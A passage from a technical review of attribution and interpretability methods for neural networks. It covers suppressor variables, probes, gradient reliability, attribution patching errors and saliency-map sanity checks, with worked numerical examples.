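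Measuring contributions does not remove the heartbeat either. Gradient times input gives (4, −3), as do basic layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. These scores are the sum of two parts:

(4, −3) = (1, 0) + (3, −3)

The part (1, 0) comes from the brain signal and (3, −3) from the heartbeat. The heartbeat's contributions cancel in the total but remain in the individual scores. PatternAttribution, proposed by Kindermans and colleagues, multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern and by the output, which gives (1, 0). Both sets of scores add up to 1, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

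Kindermans and colleagues examined VGG-16, a classifier of photographs, to find out whether real networks filter in this way. For each neuron, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the inputs and measured how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output, which it should do poorly if the estimate is good. In the higher layers, estimates that used the neuron's weights as the signal's direction did little better than random directions, while patterns learned from data did far better. This is good evidence that the weights of a trained network differ from the patterns its neurons detect.

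The whole-image results were more mixed. Covering patches of each photograph in order of importance lowered the classifier's confidence fastest when the ranking came from a version of the method with separate patterns for active and inactive neurons. A version with a single pattern per neuron did worse than scores based on the weights, so learning patterns from data does not by itself produce a better map.

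### Using a feature and encoding the answer

The heartbeat example shows that a model can use an input that does not encode y. Changing x₂ from 3 to 0 while x₁ stays at 4 raises the output from 1 to 4, so the model uses x₂. But x₂ does not encode y, because its value gives information about y only in combination with x₁.

Changing a single input is also different from changing the heartbeat itself. If the heart stopped beating for a moment, both channels would change, the inputs would become (1, 0), and the output would stay at 1. The gradient correctly gives x₂ a slope of −1, but that slope describes an artificial change to x₂ alone, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the heartbeat affects the model's answer.

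Statisticians call a feature like x₂, which has no association with the target, a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) contrasts suppressors with confounders, which influence both the target and another feature and so create a misleading association between them. It points out that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, although a user would want to respond to them differently.

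Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model will use age to adjust the reading, and an attribution method will mark age as important. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age, or reject a sound model because experts know the disease is unrelated to age.

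The paper proposes a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive a score that indicates importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME and common forms of SHAP all fail this requirement. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on artificial data with known associations between features and target. It found that many performed poorly when suppressors were present, which is consistent with the theory.

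These failures count against a method only if its scores are supposed to identify features associated with the target. Non-zero scores for suppressors are correct as measures of what the model uses. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues reply that people usually draw further conclusions from the scores. In a hiring model, a large score for sex could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from some other feature. A regulator needs to know which, but cannot tell from the score alone. Tests that delete features do not distinguish the two cases either, because deleting a suppressor also makes the model less accurate.

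Patterns are harder to define for nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, study a label that is positive when two hidden signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is an unrelated disturbance, and it can recover the label from the sign of

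f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are (5, −2, 3) and the gradient is (1, 2, 1). The suppressor x₃ gets the same score as x₁. PatternLocal fits a linear model near the input, then applies the covariance formula with more weight on nearby training examples. In this example, the derived pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

That derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, which change when nearby examples are given more weight. In a very small neighbourhood, the data are spread almost equally in all directions, so the pattern approaches the gradient and x₃ regains its score. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to show how the features vary together, but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

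The example also shows a weakness in the statistical association property. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is associated with the label on its own, since each signal is equally likely to match or not match the sign of the other. If the property were applied to each feature separately, it would rule out x₁ and x₂ along with the suppressor, even though x₁ and x₂ together carry information about the label.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images of simple block shapes hidden in noise. It beat most other methods on the nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise contained suppressors, two edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters don't use the model, so a good score on that task is weak evidence about what a model does. The filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges. The researchers also tuned every method's settings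 to match the known correct answers on a separate set of images, which users with real data could not do. PatternLocal also needs representative training data and works best when images line up with one another, as medical scans often do.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the original linear correction to a brain imaging model that predicts behaviour from the connections between brain regions. The study scores each connection by its covariance with the model's predictions, because a connection's weight in the model cannot be read directly as its contribution.

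### What a probe can miss

If gradients can mark a feature that contains no information about the answer, looking for the information directly might seem better. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. For example, they might use a probe to test whether a layer of a language model encodes whether a noun is singular or plural.

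Probes have the opposite weakness, because a model can encode information that it never uses. Add a hidden layer to the heartbeat model:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂
h₂ = x₂
f = h₁

A probe can read the heartbeat perfectly from h₂, but the output has a slope of 0 with respect to h₂, and replacing h₂'s value doesn't change the output. Here the gradient correctly indicates that the network doesn't use h₂ to produce its output, while the probe's success could lead someone to think it does.

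Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test with interventions. Probes also need labelled examples, so they can find only concepts that someone has already defined. A layer with thousands of activations contains many accidental correlations, and a probe that relies on one may fail on new kinds of data. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, raise a similar objection to attention weights, which may show where information comes from but not what it is or whether the output depends on it.

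### The case for scoring inputs

Defenders of input attribution reply that many users do not need to know the mechanism. Bereska and Gavves (2024) advocate reverse engineering in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, but they grant that attribution can help people check decisions, comply with regulations and detect bias without understanding a model's internal structure. For example, someone who learns that a classifier uses snow to separate wolves from huskies has enough reason to reject it. *Toward Transparent AI* leaves input attribution out of its survey of internal methods, but says that the exclusion does not make attribution less valuable for building safer AI.

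Researchers also still could not fully explain large models when Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review in early 2025. The review describes an attempt to express activations in the language model GPT-4 as combinations of 16 million learned features. When researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. A user who has to check a decision today may have input scores but no reliable description of the mechanism.

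Haufe, Wilming and colleagues recognise that developers may want to know which features a model uses so that they can remove the rest. In the heartbeat model, a developer deciding whether to disconnect the second electrode should look at the gradient, because the pattern gives that electrode a score of 0 even though disconnecting it would change the output.

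## How far from the input a gradient can be trusted

The heartbeat model from section 5 is linear, so its gradient predicts the exact effect of disconnecting the second electrode. In a nonlinear network, the slopes change as the input moves, and the prediction's error depends on how soon and how much they change. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, mostly between 2017 and 2019. The most precise measurements now come from language models, where researchers can compare a gradient's prediction with the measured effect of the same change.

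### Linear regions

Each linear region of a ReLU network is a flat-sided set of inputs that switch on the same neurons. The slopes are constant within a region, as section 3 explained, so the first-order prediction is exact there.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest side of its region. Let z_j be the sum inside neuron j before the ReLU, and ∇z_j the gradient of that sum with respect to the input. The neuron switches when z_j reaches zero, so the distance is

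r = min_j |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖

In the small network from section 1, at the input (3, 1), the sum inside h₁ is 5 and its gradient is (2, −1), so the nearest point where h₁ switches is 5/√5, or about 2.24, away. The sum inside h₂ is −2 and its gradient is (−1, 1), so the nearest point where h₂ switches is 2/√2, or about 1.41, away. The network's gradient of (2, −1) is therefore exact for every change shorter than 1.41. In some directions it is exact for larger changes too. For example, x₂ alone can rise by 2.

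The radius is a minimum over all hidden neurons, so a single neuron close to switching makes it tiny, and large networks have many neurons. Small changes to many pixels also add up to a large distance. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a size that Lee and colleagues' method can handle, has 268,203 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the image a distance of about 2, which is far outside a radius of 0.1.

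*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) reports that the regions of normally trained networks are too small to give meaningful guarantees. It illustrates this with a network that has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained on 128 points, so the problem does not require depth. Both papers add a term to the training objective that pushes the region boundaries away from the training examples. Like the robust training in section 2, this produces a different model from the one the user started with.

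Even a tiny trained model can divide its inputs finely. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, then recorded which ReLU neurons were on for 220,738 sampled inputs. The first layer produced 67,313 different patterns. The second produced 145,834, an average of about 1.5 samples per pattern.

A gradient can still be useful past the edge of its region. Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions can have identical slopes. Where the slopes differ, the error starts at zero and grows with the distance past the edge. In the small network, the prediction is off by 0.4 when x₂ is raised to 3.1 and by 4 when it is raised to 4. The approximation is exact within the radius, but the radius does not indicate how large the error is beyond it.

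### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Depth can multiply the number of regions much faster than it adds neurons. The function

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T to its own output gives two peaks, applying it a third time gives four, and each further layer doubles the number again. Ten layers of two neurons each produce 1,024 linear pieces, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. At randomly chosen points, the gradient would be positive about half the time and negative the other half, like noise, although the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

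This construction is extreme, and a trained network may not fold its inputs as often. Lee and colleagues attribute the instability of real networks to excess parameters.

SmoothGrad, the 2017 method from section 2, averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise ε added. Since the average of the slopes is the slope of the average,

average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇(average of f(x + ε))

The result is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, and the noise level sets the amount of blur. For the folded function, noise much wider than a fold gives an average slope close to zero, which is a fair description at that scale because x has no steady effect on the output.

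In the small network, with x₁ at 3, moving x₂ from 2.99 to 3.01 changes the gradient from (2, −1) to (−2, 3). If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to x₂ and average the gradients, the result changes only from (0.16, 0.84) to (−0.16, 1.16). The averaged gradient is much steadier, but at x₂ = 2.99 its x₂ component is positive, while the true slope for a very small step in x₂ is −1. SmoothGrad thus gives up accuracy for tiny changes to describe larger ones, and the user has to choose how large, much as users of integrated gradients have to choose a baseline. It also does little about saturation, because if the input lies deep inside a flat stretch, the noisy copies have slopes of zero too.

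### Predicting the result of a patch

It is hard to check a saliency map against the truth, because the effect of removing a pixel depends on what replaces it. Activation patching settles that question for the components of a language model, since the replacement value comes from a second prompt. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the results of all such replacements from one gradient:

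1. Run the model on both prompts and save every activation.
2. Choose a measure of the output, M, such as the difference between two logits, and run one backward pass to get its slope with respect to every activation in the run to be patched.
3. For each component, multiply the change in its activation by the slope and add up the products.

If a component's activation is a in the run to be patched and a + d in the other, the estimate is

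M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·d

Apart from its sign, attribution patching is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to a component instead of a pixel. It estimates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Nanda calculates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

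Nanda tested the estimate on GPT-2 Small using indirect object identification (IOI). After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should predict "Mary". The second prompt swaps the giver's name. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values. They were bad for the residual stream (the running state to which every layer adds its output) and for the first feed-forward layer.

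Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works for small changes, and that the model's normalisation layers make the size of a change relative to the rest of the residual stream what matters, so replacing the whole stream is as large a change as possible. The first feed-forward layer also seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. These take about 50,000 separate values, and there is little reason to expect the points on a straight line between two of them to be meaningful.

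Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then testing the top-ranked components with real patching. A false alarm does little harm, because researchers will discover it when they do the real patch. An important component with a low score is a more serious problem, because nobody will test it.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for components that the gradient misses in this way and found two common causes.

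The first is saturated attention. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a logistic function of that key's score. Suppose the score is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the other. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −0.02, about 1/45 of the true change.

They calculate this step exactly instead. They recompute the attention weights with the replaced query or key, subtract the original weights, and multiply the difference by the slope of the output with respect to the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, this correction removed many of the misses.

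The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If an estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 gives an estimate of 10, which is far too high but raises the component's average enough for someone to test it. The procedure therefore reduces the risk of misses without making the estimate more accurate. The evidence that cancellation causes the misses is mixed. Of the three neurons that gained most from the procedure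 in one test, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if effects cancel, but the third had no direct effect.

Even without these corrections, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in random groups, in tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the methods by how many forward passes each needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by real patching. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated scraps of text. It still missed many important components, especially keys and queries, but with the corrections it missed only a small minority. Most of the tests used a single pair of prompts, because measuring the true effects of so many components takes a lot of compute.

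Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for remaining misses. They patch many random sets of components and compare the average effect of sets that include a given component with that of sets that don't. This comparison gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The check assumes that the effects of the components in a set roughly add up.

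### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a formula for the error itself. Continuing the Taylor expansion by one term gives

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·d + ½dᵀHd + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each part of the activation changes. When d is small, ½dᵀHd is the largest part of the error. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path from a to a + d, the rest of the error is at most L‖d‖³/6.

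For the function f(x) = x² from section 2, moving x from 3 to 0 changes the output by −9. Multiplying the slope at 3, which is 6, by the change in x of −3 gives an estimate of −18. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−3)² = 9. Adding it to −18 gives the correct −9.

Dividing this term by the first-order estimate gives Zhang and Wang's reliability score:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2|∇M(a)·d|)

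For x², the score is 9/18 = 0.5, which equals the true error divided by the estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate can be trusted, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

For a component with thousands of values, H would have millions of entries. Zhang and Wang avoid computing H by taking the dot product of the gradient with d and differentiating the result. This gives the list Hd, and one more dot product with d gives dᵀHd. The correction takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

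If the change is large, one correction may not be enough. In the saturated attention example, the gradient predicts −0.02 and the corrected estimate is −0.10, still far from the true −0.88. The reliability score of about 4 is a warning sign here. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version splits the change into K equal steps and recomputes the correction at each step, which divides the bound on the remainder by K². With five steps, the estimate in this example becomes −0.92.

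All of this assumes that the network is smooth. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the reliability score is zero too. When x₂ rises from 1 to 4 in the small network, the first-order prediction is wrong by 4, but R does not indicate the error. The models that Zhang and Wang tested use smooth functions in place of the ReLU. Even for these models, calculating the limit on the remainder requires an estimate of L, which they obtained by sampling three points on each path. The resulting limit held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is a useful guide but can fail.

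### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the network downstream of a component, and that fixes aimed at the component's own nonlinear function will be inadequate. To test this on neurons, they compared the second derivative of the output measure with φ″, the second derivative of the neuron's function φ. The output measure's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as φ″, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04), and a correction using φ″ alone gave errors of more than 750%.

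This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the sum inside a neuron and N is everything downstream, the second derivative of N(φ(z)) is

N′(φ(z)) · φ″(z) + N″(φ(z)) · φ′(z)²

In the first term, the neuron's own curvature, φ″, is multiplied by N′, which differs from neuron to neuron. The error could therefore correlate only weakly with φ″ alone, even if the first term caused all of it.

Other figures in the same paper suggest that a neuron's own function, φ, greatly affects the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when researchers patched the value going into φ and 4.3% when they patched the value coming out. Kramár and colleagues patched the outputs of neurons for this reason.

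The claim is better supported for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a linear step, so any curvature must come from later in the network. This does not conflict with Kramár and colleagues' results on saturated attention, which concern queries and keys, the quantities that come before the softmax. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after it.

### Measured errors

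Zhang and Wang measured errors in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was IOI with swapped names. The second, "greater-than", uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which the model should favour numbers above 32. The third was completing factual statements. For the last two tasks, they created the second prompt by replacing one token with a random one. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct next token.

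The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Integrated gradients here uses ten gradients along a path that changes only the head being measured. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
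| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

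The correction helped in every row except Pythia-410M on IOI, where the change was too large for a single step. The correction overshot and more than doubled the error, but using five steps fixed this. With equal compute, the five-step correction beat integrated gradients on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven, so the correction's main advantage is speed in large models. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days of GPU time per task. The single-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on their larger models.

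The results on the factual tasks are harder to explain. Completeness guarantees that integrated gradients converge to the exact effect of the patch with enough steps, but the error for Pythia-410M was still 64% with ten. Ten steps may be too few, but on Pythia's IOI task, increasing the steps from 10 to 35 left the error at about 18%. First-order error should shrink as steps are added, so error that doesn't shrink must have another source. The 69% error for the gradient alone therefore probably overstates how much of the problem is due to curvature.

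Typical heads have much smaller errors than the top five. Across all heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1%, and one correction reduced it to 1.1%. For the residual stream, the median error was 45.4%, which fits Nanda's warning about large components.

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, a method that alters the backward pass through the softmax because the ordinary gradient there tends to underestimate effects. On the top five heads, GIM was worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. For GPT-2 on IOI, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for the plain gradient. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, which used a different measure of error, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM is meant for connections between components rather than single heads, so neither result directly tests it for that use.

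The reliability score is more useful for flagging possible errors than for measuring their size. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%. It caught 89% of those whose error exceeded half of the true effect, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. Correcting only the flagged components saves time. On GPT-2's IOI task, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. The results were less impressive elsewhere, where a threshold of 0.3 reduced the median error by only 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B.

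### Rankings

People who use attribution patching to choose which components to test need an accurate ranking more than accurate effect sizes. The ranking is good on GPT-2's IOI task. Of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects, about as many as in the known circuit for this task, the plain gradient placed 19 in its top 20, and the correction recovered all 20.

The gradient underestimates head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words. The head's measured effect of 0.765 ranks 7th among the model's 144 heads, but the gradient estimate of 0.174 ranks 27th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which brings the head into the top 20, although more than half of the shortfall remained.

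The gradient's estimates are even more accurate for small components. Zhang and Wang split the residual stream of GPT-2 into thousands of learned features and patched about 2,500 of them in each of two layers. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was at least 0.9996. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that a method based on these estimates outperformed the existing ways of finding circuits, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

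IOI on GPT-2 is a favourable case, though. On the greater-than task, GPT-2's gradients recovered only 49% of the top 20 heads, and the five-step correction raised this to 54%. On factual prompts, gradients recovered 31% of the top five heads in Pythia-410M, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 47% in Gemma-2-2B.

Across all heads, the gradient's rank correlation with the measured effects (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. At these values, the gradient puts two randomly chosen heads in the right order about 68% and 86% of the time, respectively. The correction changed the correlations by at most 0.015. Zhang and Wang call the overall ranking strong, which is a fair description of the 0.72 result but overstates the 0.35 one.

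### Fully trained models

The least favourable results come from McCann, who replaced components with their average values in five versions of the bracket-tracking model and compared the change in the loss (the error that training minimises) with the change the gradient predicted. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of the five models, higher predicted changes tended to go with lower actual changes. Integrated gradients with 32 steps had correlations above 0.9995 in all five, as expected from completeness. In Pythia-70m, a model trained on ordinary text, the correlation was 0.05 for the gradient and 0.98 for integrated gradients.

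According to McCann, gradients become small and noisy once training has converged, so they predict little about large changes. We would expect this in the bracket model because its accuracy on unseen sequences was close to 100%. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the slope of the loss is close to zero, even though damaging a component can raise the loss sharply. Measuring a logit instead of the loss would avoid this particular cause of small gradients.

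The tests also used very few components. Each bracket model had ten, which makes a correlation of −0.2 hard to distinguish from zero. The Pythia test used six, each an entire block of the network, and Nanda had already found the method unreliable for such large components. The results are a good reason not to use plain gradients on whole blocks, but they do not contradict the much better results for single heads and features.

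### Taking the gradient at the midpoint

For large changes, it matters where along the path someone takes the gradient. At the midpoint between a and a + d, the second-order errors on the two sides cancel:

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M(a + d/2)·d + a remainder of third order

When x goes from 3 to 0, the slope of x² at the midpoint, 1.5, is 3, which gives the exact change of −9. In the saturated attention example, the midpoint is a score of 2, and the slope there gives an estimated change of −0.84. The true change is −0.88, and the gradient at the starting point gave an estimate of −0.02.

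Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested midpoint gradients against patches of the model's whole state at one position in one layer. They covered more than 18,000 locations in six models with up to a billion parameters. In each model, the median estimate was 1.01 to 1.03 times the measured effect. At 79% to 86% of the locations, the midpoint gradient was closer to the measured effect than the gradient at the start was. Its estimates were worst in the middle layers, where the median was up to 5% to 10% too high.

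Nanda's estimates failed on these same large components, so much of the error seems to come from taking the gradient at one end of the path. Averaging also helped. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared mean effects over many pairs of prompts, which lets errors on individual pairs cancel. The error on a single pair could be much larger.

Computing a midpoint gradient at a location takes more computation than patching it. Each location needs its own forward pass with the halfway state in place, followed by a backward pass, whereas patching needs only a forward pass. But the gradient gives a slope for every direction within the state, so one calculation can estimate the effects of many parts of it.

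## Whether the scores depend on what the model has learned

Saliency maps of photographs are harder to check than estimates of a patch's effect, so people have often judged them by whether they look sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why this is risky. They compared maps from an image classifier with the output of a standard edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

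"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes a minimum requirement for attribution maps. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning.

### Randomising weights and labels

In their weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and drew a new map at each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the rest trained.

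In their label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on the mislabelled images. These networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. The maps for these networks should therefore differ from those for a network that learned the true labels.

The weight test used Inception v3, which is a large photo classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks. To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of the scores with and without their signs. They also used SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between the directions of the maps' edges.

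Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which has many channels, each a coarse grid covering the image. It averages the gradient over each channel, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero.

Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test. It follows the ordinary backward pass but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which produces clean outlines. Adebayo and colleagues reported that its maps did not change however much of the network they randomised. *When Explanations Lie* confirmed that this was partly due to a bug in their code, which kept the maps identical when early layers became random. After the fix, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. A method that does not respond to the last layer cannot fully explain the prediction, because that layer determines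 the class.

### Maps that look alike but rank pixels differently

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages of randomisation. SSIM and the rank correlation of the scores' absolute values stayed high, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

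The shape remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each has a slope of 1, so gradient times input gives (5, 3, 1, 0). If randomisation flips the signs of the first and third slopes, the scores become (−5, 3, −1, 0). The absolute values are unchanged, but the rank correlation between the signed scores is −0.4. Random slopes would also differ in size, but a pixel with a value of zero would still score zero.

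Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, replied that their method passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The signed correlations reported by Adebayo and colleagues support this claim. The warning about judging maps by eye also holds, because many maps drop the signs, and a viewer could easily accept such a map from a network with random weights.

Even plain gradients can show outlines when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that passes one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge. An outline in a map can therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from anything it learned.

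### Why some backward rules ignore later layers

Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that, like guided backpropagation, the z⁺-rule, the αβ-rule with its usual settings, and PatternAttribution (from section 5) gave nearly the same maps when later layers were random.

They proved why this happens for the z⁺-rule. The rule passes on only positive shares of relevance, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list.

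A network with two neurons in each layer shows the effect. Suppose each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to one neuron in the layer below and 30% to the other. Suppose also that one class's explanation starts with all its relevance on one neuron, and another class's starts with all of it on the other neuron.

| Layers passed | Explanation of class 1 | Explanation of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
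| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The two explanations start with nothing in common but are almost the same after five layers. Ordinary gradients avoid this because they use the signed weights, so positive and negative amounts can keep the two explanations different. Basic layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also avoids it because it is equivalent to gradient times input on ReLU networks.

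Mixing is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects only to a small area. To measure the mixing in trained networks, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf replaced the relevance at the top with random lists and propagated them down through the network. Under nearly all the altered rules, the lists ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was an exception. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when the researchers removed this feature, DeepLIFT converged too.

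In practice, this means a map may not depend on which class it is supposed to explain. In a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 photographs, the affected methods' maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. People may have overlooked the problem because most test photographs contain a single object.

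Using the basic rule in the final layers and the αβ-rule elsewhere helps only partly. In VGG-16, randomisation then changed the maps, but mostly by making them stronger or weaker in different areas, while the fine detail stayed the same. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, the maps still converged across the whole image.

The proof covers the z⁺-rule and other rules that pass on only non-negative relevance. For PatternAttribution, the explanation is based on measurements from a single set of patterns. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another account, in which maps from altered backward rules represent the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each input. That would change how to read the maps, but they would still be unsuitable for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

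### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too, so similar maps for the two networks could both be correct.

They designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would look different:

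- Half the digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones.
- Some pictures contained a digit and a geometric shape, and separate networks learned to identify either the digit or the change made to the picture.
- Pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, took their label from whichever photograph belonged to a chosen group of classes.

In the last task, a network with a test accuracy of about 77% produced maps that highlighted only the relevant photograph. Maps from a random network and from one not trained on this task highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason from it to prefer one over the other. They add that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

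Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps and does not contradict *When Explanations Lie*. They chose tasks for which a trained network's early layers would differ from a random network's. Guided backpropagation responds to early layers, so it should pass on these tasks. A method could pass these tests and still give the same map for two classes in one network.

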